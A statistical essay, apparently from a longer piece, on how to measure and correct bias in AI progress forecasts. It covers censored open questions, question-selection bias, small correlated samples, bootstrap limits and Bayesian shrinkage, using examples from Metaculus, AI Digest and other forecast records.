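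Lehmann then examined 2,018 yes/no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 of them, or 1.7 percent, were scheduled for a later date, but including them raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus accounts for this in its public track record.

The same selection can give away answers when researchers test AI forecasting systems on past questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that it affected at least 3.8 percent of one question set and 10 percent of another. One question asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If a test set built in 2024 treats that question as resolved, the answer has to be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer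 could already have been verified.

The rule is impractical for AGI questions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) closes on 1 January 2200. In October 2026 it was still open, and the crowd's median forecast was September 2027. If the event happens then, strictly applying the rule would keep the question out of the record for another 172 years.

Lehmann prefers to collect forecasts as distributions over time, because they give the probability of arrival by any chosen date. Using today as that date turns an open date question into a yes/no question, and the expected count is calculated from these probabilities. The check date should be chosen in advance, because someone who checks just after a run of breakthroughs will find too many early arrivals.

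### Milestones met but never marked

Every repair that uses open questions assumes that the events in those questions have not yet happened. If an event has happened but nobody has resolved the question, the record overstates the wait, which makes the forecast dates look too early.

Metaculus had a backlog of this kind in 2021. Someone who had written many of its AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later they had not been. According to comments on the site, one of the three open questions in Dillon's highest band should perhaps have been resolved already. Counting it as having happened raises the number of events among the 11 likelier questions from four to five. The chance of a count that low then rises from 3 percent to 12 percent, again using the middle of each band.

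A modest backlog of unresolved questions can create a false correction. Suppose the example forecast is exactly right, but one in five events that happen is never marked as resolved. After five years, the record shows 19.5 percent resolved instead of 24.4 percent. If the forecaster keeps the log standard deviation at 1, this shortfall implies a time ratio of 1.18, which moves the median from 10 years to 11.8.

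Some milestones go unrecorded because nobody runs the test. The criteria for Metaculus's weakly general AI question include exploring all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. AI companies have little reason to run this test. The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be feasible, but Levermore could count only public achievements. Levermore's 90 percent interval for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about nine, so progress could have been slightly slower than forecast or much faster.

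The best remedy is to check every open question by hand. Where that is impractical, Kaplan and Meier suggest treating cases that may have ended unnoticed as lost just after their last examination. A question last checked in 2024 would then count as open until 2024, and its waiting time would not include the two years since.

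## Which AI questions get written and scored

A forecasting record covers only the questions that people chose to write, even if every question is resolved correctly. Question-selection bias is the distortion in measured errors that comes from the choice of which questions to write, resolve and score. It can make forecasters appear to have an average error when they have none, or hide one that exists.

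### What people write questions about

A forecasting question needs an answer that people can agree on later, which rules out much of what they want to know about AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Automation is also hard to define. If a restaurant owner redesigned the business around machines instead of automating the waiters' existing jobs, a question about the share of existing work automated would miss the change. Test scores are much easier to use, and five of the 11 questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey were about benchmarks.

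Tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. Cotra makes this point in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a review of ten forecasts Cotra made in January. Cotra had given an 80 percent chance that by the end of 2026 AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the same chance that it would be able to organise a child's birthday party. By mid-August several AI systems had perfect scores at the Olympiad, but Cotra could find no clear case of AI organising such a party.

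Fast progress on easily specified tasks causes forecast errors only if forecasters don't expect it. They apparently didn't in Prieto's tournament, where benchmark scores exceeded the forecasts while computing power and paper counts fell short. On that evidence, including many benchmarks in a question set raises the measured pace of progress relative to forecasts. In 2025 it would have lowered the measured pace for Cotra, who was too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

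Question writers also prefer questions whose answers are uncertain. These questions worsen even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's Brier score, which averages p × (1 − p) for events with probability p, but they don't bias the measured pace in either direction.

Yes/no questions about striking developments seem to lower the measured pace. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) found that forecasts on such questions implied more events than happened. This may be because events vivid enough to inspire a question also seem likelier than they are, but that is a guess, and the data can't distinguish it from general optimism about AI.

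### What laboratories work on

AI companies choose which tests to work on, and their choices affect the scores. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which Anthropic often lists first when it announces a model. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. This attention can raise a score faster than it raises general ability. Forecasters can allow for this, and some who expected fast progress on SWE-Bench Verified gave such optimisation as a reason, but the median forecast turned out too high.

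Measured progress is slower on benchmarks that people neglect. Dillon's review included some that nobody seemed to have tried to improve results on. Another question was how many machines would reach a given speed on Graph500, a supercomputer test. The answer depended on both how fast the machines were and whether people kept using the test.

Even well-known benchmarks can have missing results. The 2025 outcome for RE-Bench, 1.13, came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had evaluated them. If so, the pace multiplier of 1.06 is too low.

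Forecasters also have to guess what companies will publish. Many of those who explained their Cybench forecasts thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny. Part of the large Cybench error may therefore come from misjudging what companies would report. Using that part to move an AGI date earlier would treat companies' openness as evidence of faster progress.

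### What gets resolved

The published analyses cover only part of the questions that people wrote.

| Question set | Questions written | Questions analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI questions, 2021 review | 259 | 64 | 25% |
| Metaculus AI progress tournament, June 2023 | 111 | 69 | 62% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2025 | 172 | 38 | 22% |

Many of the missing questions hadn't come due. The next large group from the persuasion tournament, for example, will resolve in 2030. So the shares don't show how many questions dropped out because they were ambiguous or because nobody dealt with them. Dillon also left out four resolved yes/no questions that had little to do with AI timelines, such as whether membership of a Metaculus workshop would double.

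Neglected questions were common enough to matter in the 2021 set. Up to 40 questions were overdue, more than half as many as the 64 that Dillon analysed. Sempere observes that forecasting projects often end when the person running them moves on.

The effect on the measured error depends on why a question stayed open. Missing an event that happened makes progress look slower than it was, while failing to record that an event didn't happen makes progress look faster. We can't tell which is more common without resolving the missing questions.

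Voided questions are just as hard to interpret. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the question was voided because OpenAI dropped that category. If the organisers had counted it as a "no", the expected number of rises would have increased from 1.55 to 1.95, compared with three actual rises, and the Brier score would have improved from 0.26 to 0.23. If OpenAI had kept the category and raised the rating, there would have been four rises, and the score would have worsened to 0.28.

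### What forecasters revisit and repeat

People tend to revisit a forecast when the news makes it look wrong. Cotra abandoned the time-horizon forecast in March 2026 because it already looked too low, and a run of AI results in mathematics prompted the August review. Early reviews like these and Todd's in October can show that a forecast was too cautious but not yet that it was too bold, so they raise the measured pace.

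Cotra reduced this bias by scoring all ten forecasts instead of only the one about mathematics. Five of the milestones had an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of the year and five had a 20 percent chance, so the expected number of successes was five. By 13 August, AI had clearly reached two of them by solving the Olympiad problem and completing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old. Two more were arguable. AI had probably made a passable visual novel, and it had proved new theorems but perhaps couldn't have written them up for a top journal.

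If each milestone had a constant daily chance of arriving, the forecasts implied about 3.7 successes by that date. The actual count is two or four, depending on how the arguable cases are scored, so the count alone doesn't show that progress was faster than forecast. Cotra's overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. But Cotra declined to mechanically raise the probabilities of more extreme milestones, partly because the tasks had been easy to specify.

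Surprising errors also get repeated more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2022 tournament gives four AI results, all underestimates, though the resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress. A later post from the institute repeats three of the four. That selection is reasonable for a post about AI research, but anyone collecting forecast errors from such summaries would find mostly underestimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, likewise uses Steinhardt's MATH results to show that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress.

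### Predictions chosen to be bold

The predictions in the State of AI Report, an annual review of the AI industry, seem to err in the opposite direction. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the editors grade in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

The full list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes 23 misses, 22 of which are events that had not happened by the deadline. In 2021, for instance, the editors predicted that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion, but a year later it was worth about $165 billion. The exception is a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

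Almost all the predictions say that something will happen within a year, and these can fail only if the event doesn't happen in time. The grades don't record how early a hit came, so they can't show that the editors expected an event too late. These misses alone are therefore not enough to conclude that forecasters expect AI to change the world too soon.

The misses also don't show that the editors were overconfident. The editors choose mostly unlikely events, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". They also don't attach probabilities to their predictions. If they thought each one had about an even chance, they should have expected about 33 full hits out of 69, which is how many they got.

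The mix of subjects also affects measured accuracy. In the State of AI Report's analysis of its predictions up to the 2024 edition, predictions about industry scored 75 percent and those about research 63 percent, but those about investment and geopolitics scored only 38 percent each, with a partial hit counted as half. A set with more questions about takeovers and trade policy would have had more misses, even with the same progress in AI research.

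The editors grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. They predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model they cite had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.53 percent, against a best of 90.88 percent. They also say they never edit a prediction's wording, but according to a note in the list, they broadened one about buying a chip company to "acquires or builds" in the 2024 edition and counted it as a hit. With stricter grading, more of the predicted events would count as not having happened.

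Public predictions that weren't written to be scored leave even more to the grader's judgment. *Predictions Ranking Methodology*, from the university laboratory LabDerIA, describes a journalistic collection of predictions for 2025 that had no probabilities, exact deadlines or criteria for checking them. The laboratory's own method requires all three and rates predictions for vagueness on a scale from 0 to 5. Without such rules, the direction of the measured error depends largely on how the grader reads each claim.

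The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers had a list of tasks that the organisers fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. Asterisk counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late.

### One question removes the shift

Leaving out one question raised the mean pace multiplier in the 2025 AI Digest survey. The mean of 1.20 excludes the question on public concern, which had a multiplier of 0.30 and measured the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem. A multiplier of 1.20 moves the example forecast's median from 10 years to 8.3.

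The log errors of the first six questions sum to 1.11. Adding the public concern question, which has a log error of −1.21, brings the total to about −0.09. The mean over seven questions is then −0.013, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.99. The shift almost disappears, and the example forecast's median becomes 10.1 years.

The result also depends on how we measure public concern. Besides the starting value of 0.38 percent, the survey organisers gave a second one, 0.45 percent, averaged over a longer period. Using the second value lowers the seven-question mean to 0.94. Measuring the rise in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale lowers the mean further, to 0.90 with the first starting value and 0.86 with the second.

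There are good reasons to leave out the question about how many people name technology as the main problem. It measures attention more than progress, and it covers all computer technology, not just AI. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a round number such as 1 or 2 percent. On a logarithmic scale, those answers are a factor of two apart, even though both mean that almost nobody names technology.

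But anyone who excludes the question now already knows that this moves the AGI date earlier. The reason for excluding it may also apply to revenue, which measures sales rather than what AI can do. Excluding both leaves the five benchmarks, which give 1.15. A median would be less sensitive to one extreme answer, but including the question lowers it too, from 1.20 with six questions to 1.06 with seven.

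The next table gives new calculations from the survey's published figures, using the logarithmic scale and the first starting value for public concern.

| Questions and weights | Mean pace multiplier | Example forecast's median becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 1.52 | 6.6 years |
| Benchmarks and revenue, half each | 1.32 | 7.6 years |
| Six questions, equal weights | 1.20 | 8.3 years |
| Five benchmarks only | 1.15 | 8.7 years |
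| Seven questions, equal weights | 0.99 | 10.1 years |
| Benchmarks, revenue and public concern, one-third each | 0.81 | 12.4 years |

All six rows use the same forecasts and outcomes. No row includes the survey's risk-rating questions, because a yes/no answer has no pace multiplier.

### Fixing the set, sampling it and reporting all of it

Organisers can prevent some of this selection by fixing the questions before anyone knows the answers, so that nobody can add a question later because its result is interesting. For 2026, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest asked about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up researchers, and stopped taking forecasts in January.

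Fixing the questions in advance doesn't prevent arguments about how to combine the results. AI Digest fixed its 2025 questions in advance, and the average still depends on whether public concern is included. A full plan would also specify the weights, starting values and scales, and what happens if a company abandons the measure. Someone still has to judge unclear outcomes. Lifland, who did so for the 2025 survey and chose its scoring method, also took part in it, but stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because of those roles.

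Random sampling removes the choice of individual questions. ForecastBench, a test of AI systems' forecasting ability, comes close to this. It combines questions from prediction markets with questions that software generates from databases, then samples new rounds on a rolling basis, according to Epoch AI. Database questions can enter the pool even if no one finds them exciting. But the databases cover subjects such as armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. A random sample represents only the pool it is drawn from, so errors in forecasting share prices are weak evidence about errors in AGI forecasts.

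A small random sample is also noisy. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven numerical questions in the 2025 survey. The mean pace multiplier for each set of three ranges from 0.62 to 1.53, with 19 sets above 1 and 16 below. Chance alone could therefore move the ten-year median to as little as 6.5 years or as much as 16.

Reporting every question lets readers see what a summary left out, as Metaculus did when it answered its critic in 2023. But Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who carried out that review, said that choosing the right set of questions for judging a record was still an open problem. They also warned that a good record across all the AI questions wouldn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

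Complete reporting still leaves out questions that nobody wrote. Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions about a vague concept, such as a few definitions of AGI, and combining the answers into an index. This reduces dependence on any one definition, but it costs more and can bore forecasters. Some concepts, such as AI "disempowering humanity", remain too vague to measure.

### Choosing the weights

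If a set contains too many questions of one kind, we can average the log errors within each category before combining the categories:

overall log error = w₁ × (average in category 1) + w₂ × (average in category 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. The AI Futures Project used equal weights when it graded *AI 2027*. Equal weighting is still a choice. In the 2025 survey, it gives benchmarks five-sevenths of the total because AI Digest happened to ask about five of them. A weight of just 13 percent on public concern is enough to cancel the shift implied by the other six questions in that survey.

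The weight given to each category of question should reflect how well errors in that category predict the error in an AGI date. We can't estimate that from past errors, because we would need many resolved AGI forecasts, along with the same forecasters' errors on benchmarks, revenue and other indicators. Statisticians sometimes give more weight to the categories they can measure most precisely, but those categories may be irrelevant to AGI.

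In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who expect AGI at very different times can therefore forecast benchmarks about equally well, partly because they disagree about what benchmarks mean. Ege Erdil, for example, expects AGI to take decades and doubts that benchmark scores are a good guide to it, while Lifland gives them more weight.

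The AI Futures Project notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks, so a naive reading would put AI on track for their median date of 2030. The same reasoning would give an earlier date if applied to revenue and a later one if applied to public concern.

A theory of how AGI will arrive can justify a choice of weights. Someone who expects AI to reach AGI by automating its own research should give the most weight to how much AI speeds up researchers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relies on that speed-up in its August 2026 model and also makes a forecast from revenue. But selection also affects measurements of the speed-up. METR's study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

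A forecaster who chooses a category must still choose a measure within it. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in *AI 2027*. Its valuation was behind, according to the AI Futures Project, reaching $500 billion in October, while the scenario had companies at that level in June. A forecaster who treats commercial success as the best guide to AGI could therefore argue for either an earlier or a later date, depending on the measure.

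*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and looking for indicators that predict AI's abilities further ahead. Such work could show that errors on one kind of question predict errors two or five years later. That relationship would be a better basis for weights than the number of questions people happened to write. Applying those weights to AGI would still mean assuming that the relationship holds over a longer period and for a different kind of milestone.

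## What a small and correlated sample can support

Even after choosing which questions to count and how to weight them, a forecaster has only a few errors to average. Six questions in the 2025 AI Digest survey give a mean pace multiplier of 1.20, which moves the example forecast's median from 10 years to 8.3. Six other questions would have given a different mean, and the spread of the errors gives a first estimate of how much the mean would vary. The survey calculations in this section are new and use the published forecasts and outcomes.

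### The uncertainty of an average

The six log errors have a mean of 0.186 and a standard deviation, s, of 0.294. If they are independent, the uncertainty of their mean is:

standard error = s ÷ √n = 0.294 ÷ √6 = 0.12

With only six errors, the t distribution gives a 95 percent range that extends 2.57 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The range is −0.12 to 0.49 on the log scale, or 0.88 to 1.64 as a pace multiplier, so the corrected median could be from 6.1 to 11.3 years. If these forecasters had no bias, an average error at least as far from zero as the observed one would occur about 18 percent of the time.

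That range covers only the uncertainty in the correction, which adds to the AGI forecast's own spread.

We can also drop each question in turn to see how much the result depends on it.

| Question left out | Mean pace multiplier | Example forecast's median becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 8.3 years |
| RE-Bench | 1.23 | 8.1 years |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1.31 | 7.6 years |
| Cybench | 1.12 | 8.9 years |
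| OSWorld | 1.18 | 8.5 years |
| FrontierMath | 1.24 | 8.0 years |
| Revenue | 1.15 | 8.7 years |

The date moves earlier in every row, but this is a weak test because dropping one question changes the sample much less than replacing all six would. Adding just the question on public concern cancels the shift.

Leaving questions out also provides a small test of the correction itself. Correcting each forecast using the average error of the other five improves the forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and worsens the other three. The root mean square log error falls by about 1 percent, from 0.327 to 0.322.

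### Resampling six numbers

The bootstrap is a popular way to estimate uncertainty without assuming that errors follow a normal curve. For the survey it works like this:

1. Draw six errors at random from the six, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Average them.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95 percent range.

The resulting range for the pace is roughly 0.97 to 1.48, which would put the corrected median between 6.7 and 10.3 years. The pace range is only about 70 percent as wide as the one from the t distribution, but the extra precision is false.

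*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives two reasons why bootstrap percentile ranges are too narrow for small samples. First, resampled averages vary too little, by a factor of √((n − 1) ÷ n), which is 0.91 for six errors. Second, the percentile range doesn't allow for the chance that the sample's own spread is too small. For six errors, this is like using 1.96 standard errors where 2.57 are needed, which narrows the range by a further factor of 0.76. For normally distributed data, a nominal 95 percent range misses the true value on each side 7.7 percent of the time with five observations and 4.8 percent with ten, instead of 2.5 percent. The same calculation for six gives 6.7 percent on each side, so the range contains the true value about 87 percent of the time.

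Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because they all reuse the same six errors. About a third of them leave out Cybench, and none can include a surprise larger than Cybench's. Hesterberg adjusts for small samples by taking more extreme percentiles, roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th for five observations, but coverage at that size is still poor. Switching to the median reduces the influence of extreme errors but makes the bootstrap even less reliable, because the median of a small sample depends on only one or two values. Hesterberg thinks it is backward to treat the bootstrap as a small-sample method, and suggests that assuming a shape for the distribution may be better for the very smallest samples.

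### One breakthrough, many errors

Both ranges treat the six errors as independent, but one advance in AI can affect several questions at once. For example, the announcement of OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores on both SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath. Scores don't always rise together, though. Epoch AI reports that the best RE-Bench score rose only from 0.60 to 0.61.

Scores on different benchmarks generally rise together. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs that test different kinds of skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension of general capability dominates the data.

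These figures probably overstate the correlation between forecast errors. They measure how similarly models rank on two tests, and a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Forecasters already expect models to improve on many tests together, so only the unexpected part of the improvement makes their errors correlated.

Medical researchers have a standard way to allow for such dependence. If every pair of n errors has correlation ρ, the effective sample size is:

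effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four doctors each recruit 32 patients. The correlation between patients of the same doctor is just 0.017. The design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.017, or 1.53, so the 128 patients provide as much information as 84 independent ones. The trial's chance of detecting the expected effect drops from 80 percent to 61 percent.

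Nobody knows ρ for AI forecast errors, so the next table tries several values.

| Number of questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 41 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1 ÷ ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, any number of questions counts as at most five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in a more general model in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the limits "tend to be remarkably low".

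Adding periods helps much more than adding questions about the same period. Killip and colleagues calculate that four doctors would need about 80 patients each, 320 in all, to reach the intended statistical power, while 16 doctors would need only ten each. For AI forecasts, suppose errors have a correlation of 0.2 within a year and none between years. Forty questions about one year would count as about 4.5 independent questions, while ten questions a year for four years would count as about 14. A surprise can last longer than a year, which would reduce the advantage of spreading questions over several years.

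With a correlation of 0.3, the survey's design effect is 2.5, which raises the standard error from 0.12 to 0.19. The 95 percent range for the pace widens to 0.74–1.96, so the corrected median could be anywhere from 5.1 to 13.5 years.

Even that range is too narrow, because a surprise that shifts all six errors together adds nothing to the scatter from which we calculated s. On average, s² is only 1 − ρ times the true variance of the errors. Allowing for this as well raises the standard error to 0.23. We also can't estimate ρ from the survey, because a surprise that shifted all the 2025 results together would look the same as a lasting bias. To separate the two, we would need results from the same kind of forecasters in other years.

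### Too few events on Metaculus

Correlation also weakens the main evidence that Metaculus users once expected too much AI progress, which is that only 11 events happened when forecasts on 41 yes/no questions had implied about 17.5. Dillon's 2021 review tested the difference with the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible count when the questions are independent but have different probabilities. We can build it up one question at a time. When we add a question with probability p, the chance of exactly k events becomes:

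new P(k) = old P(k) × (1 − p) + old P(k − 1) × p

The last term covers the case where k − 1 events had already occurred and the new question adds one. After all 41 questions, the chance of 11 events or fewer was 2.5 percent.

Correlation doesn't change the expected count, but it makes very high and very low counts more likely. If the questions were independent, the variance of the count would be the sum of p × (1 − p) over all of them. The review reported an average of 0.2032 for p × (1 − p), which is the Brier score that perfect calibration would give. The variance would therefore be about 41 × 0.2032, or 8.3, and the standard deviation would be about 2.9 events.

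A normal curve with the variance multiplied by the design effect gives a rough probability for correlated questions. With no correlation, the chance of 11 or fewer is about 2 percent, close to the exact figure. It rises to 6 percent with a correlation of 0.02, 12 percent with 0.05 and 24 percent with 0.2. A correlation about as small as the one among the doctors' patients would raise the probability above the conventional 5 percent threshold.

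### When a correction does harm

A correction can remove a real bias and still make forecasts worse, because it adds its own estimation error. Let b be the true average log error, σ² the variance of single errors and n the number of independent past errors. The expected squared error of a new forecast is:

- without correction: σ² + b²
- after subtracting the average past error: σ² + σ² ÷ n

Correcting helps if the number of questions, n, is greater than σ² ÷ b², where b is the true bias. If the survey's estimates were exactly right, three questions would be enough. If the true bias were 0.1 (a pace of about 1.11), it would take nine questions, and if it were 0.05, it would take 35.

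Correlated errors can make the requirement impossible to meet. If the correlation ρ is 0.3 and σ is 0.294, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many questions the survey asks about one year. A full correction then makes forecasts worse on average whenever the true bias is below 0.16, which corresponds to a pace of about 1.17.

Fitting a slope as well requires more data. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, a thesis that tests such corrections on company cash-flow forecasts, derives the smallest sample for which a regression correction should beat the raw forecast:

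minimum n = (random error variance ÷ squared systematic error, rounded up) + 3

The systematic error includes errors in both the average and the slope. If the random part of the log errors has a variance of 0.36, the average bias is 0.186 and the slope needs no correction, the minimum sample is 14 questions. Blanc treats the formula as a rough guide that assumes normal data, and advises using substantially more observations if outliers are likely.

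The formula also assumes that the bias stays the same. Subtracting the full old bias of 0.186 makes forecasts worse if the new bias is less than half the old one, because the correction then overshoots by more than the error it removes. Subtracting only half the old bias makes them worse only if the new bias is less than a quarter of the old one.

Economists have tested bias corrections on much longer records than any in AI. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) used the average past error to correct professional forecasts made three quarters ahead. They used only data available at the time and made no corrections until they had 40 quarters of it. The correction still increased the squared error for 11 of 12 economic series, by 42 percent for one inflation measure. For ten-year US government bond yields, it reduced the squared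 error by 29 percent. Yields had been falling for decades and forecasters kept underestimating the fall, so the bias lasted long enough to correct. Eva and Winkler think unstable biases are a more likely explanation for the failures than a shortage of data.

Inflation forecasts show that a partial correction can do less harm than a full one. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2026) corrected one-year-ahead forecasts from 1980 to 2018 by their average error over the previous five or ten years. In the first of three versions of the test, the full correction increased the typical error by 12 percent with the five-year average and 22 percent with the ten-year average. Applying half the correction reduced the error by 1 percent with the five-year average and increased it by 7 percent with the ten-year average. Half the correction did better than the full correction in every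 comparison in all three versions. The best result, a 6 percent reduction in error, came from applying half the correction only after a statistical test had detected a bias. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

Correcting a forecast by a fixed fraction of the latest error works well when errors persist from one period to the next. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, add half of the latest error to the next forecast. This lowers the mean squared error of monthly forecasts of airline traffic in 1953 from 150 to 103. Half was also a good starting point in a survey of economic forecasters, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. That is discouraging for AI forecasts, where an annual survey provides only one new error a year.

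However, a forecast can be worth adjusting even when its bias isn't statistically significant. *Improving the accuracy of forward exchange rate forecasts* (2007) found that simple adjustments for recent bias could significantly improve forecasts of the pound against the dollar even in such cases.

### Shrinking the correction

Shrinkage replaces the choice between correcting fully and not at all with a fraction that depends on the evidence. In its Bayesian form, the forecaster first states a prior, meaning a distribution for the lasting log pace before seeing the survey. A prior centred on zero treats forecasts that are too slow and too fast as equally likely. The correction is then:

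weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + standard error²)

shrunken log pace = weight × measured log pace

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the lasting pace is between 0.74 and 1.35 times the forecast one. With independent errors, the weight is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.0144), or 0.86. Multiplying 0.186 by 0.86 gives 0.16, which corresponds to a pace of 1.17, and the median becomes 8.5 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the weight falls to 0.71 and the pace to 1.14, and the median rises to 8.8 years. The larger standard error of 0.23, which allows for the hidden shared surprise, gives a pace of 1.13 and a median of 8.9 years.

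The survey leaves the direction of the bias less certain than these similar medians suggest. If the standard errors are treated as known, the probability that the lasting pace is above 1 is 92 percent with independent errors and 80 percent with a correlation of 0.3 between errors.

The table shows how the result depends on the width of the prior.

| Prior standard deviation | Pace, independent errors | Median | Pace, correlation of 0.3 | Median |
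|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 9.3 years | 1.04 | 9.6 years |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 8.7 years | 1.10 | 9.1 years |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 8.5 years | 1.14 | 8.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 8.4 years | 1.18 | 8.5 years |
| No shrinkage | 1.20 | 8.3 years | 1.20 | 8.3 years |

Croushore's rule of halving corresponds to a prior as wide as the standard error, which is 0.12 if the errors are independent and 0.19 if their correlation is 0.3. In the leave-one-out test on the survey, correcting each question by half the average error of the other five gives a root mean square log error of 0.310, compared with 0.322 for the full correction and 0.327 for none. These differences are small and come from only six questions, so they are weak evidence for any particular fraction.

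The centre of the prior matters too, and more so when the errors are correlated. Someone who believed that these forecasters expect too much progress might centre the prior on a pace of 0.75, and someone who believed the opposite might choose 1.25. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and independent errors, their corrected medians are 8.9 and 8.3 years. With a correlation of 0.3, the medians are 9.5 and 8.2 years. The prior could come from data if similar forecasters had several years of scored surveys. The existing records contain errors in both directions, which supports centring the prior near zero bias, but they give little indication of how wide it should be.

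## Whether forecasters have already corrected themselves

The AI Digest survey closed in January 2025, but the example forecast starts in December 2026. The forecaster has had most of a year to read the survey's results and may already have moved the AGI date in response. If so, adjusting the forecast for the survey's average error would correct for the same error twice.

### Counting an error twice

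Suppose the author's median was 12 years until the results came out, and the author multiplied it by 0.83 to get 10. Multiplying by 0.83 again gives 8.3 years, which is too early if the first correction was right. Only the bias that remains needs correcting:

remaining log error = (1 − share already absorbed) × measured log error

The survey's mean log error was 0.186. If forecasters have already corrected for half of this error, the ten-year median should become 9.1 years. If they have corrected for all of it, the median should stay at ten years. If they have overcorrected, moving their forecasts 1.5 times as far as the error justified, the median should become 11 years.

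The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts show how a second correction can go wrong. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved the model's date for the Automated Coder one month earlier to account for the grading of *AI 2027*. The resulting median was November 2027, 15 months away. An outsider who knew only that progress had run at 75 percent of the scenario's pace might divide those 15 months by 0.75 and get April 2028, although Kokotajlo had used the same evidence to move the date earlier. The 75 percent figure measures the error of a scenario from April 2025, while the August forecast is a new one with its own errors.

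Forecasters can also correct the spread of their forecasts in advance. The project's model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of its three forecasters, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model because three ways of estimating the date had produced similar dates. Widening both forecasts by the same factor would correct Halstead's for overconfidence twice.

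### Nordhaus's test

Forecasters rarely say how far they have corrected for past errors, but their revisions may show it. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available when it is made. A weaker condition, which is easier to test, requires only that forecasters use all the information in their own past forecasts. If they do, their revisions should be uncorrelated with their earlier revisions.

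The reasoning is simplest for a probability. If someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30 percent chance today but expects to say 40 percent next month, they already have reason to say 40. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The test is a regression over repeated forecasts of the same event:

revision = a + b × previous revision + error

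Suppose news justifies moving an AGI date from 2036 to 2032, but the forecaster moves only half the remaining distance each quarter. The forecasts are then 2034, 2033 and mid-2032. Each revision is half the one before, which makes the next one predictable. This under-reaction makes b positive. An overreacting forecaster might move to 2030 and then back to 2032, which makes b negative.

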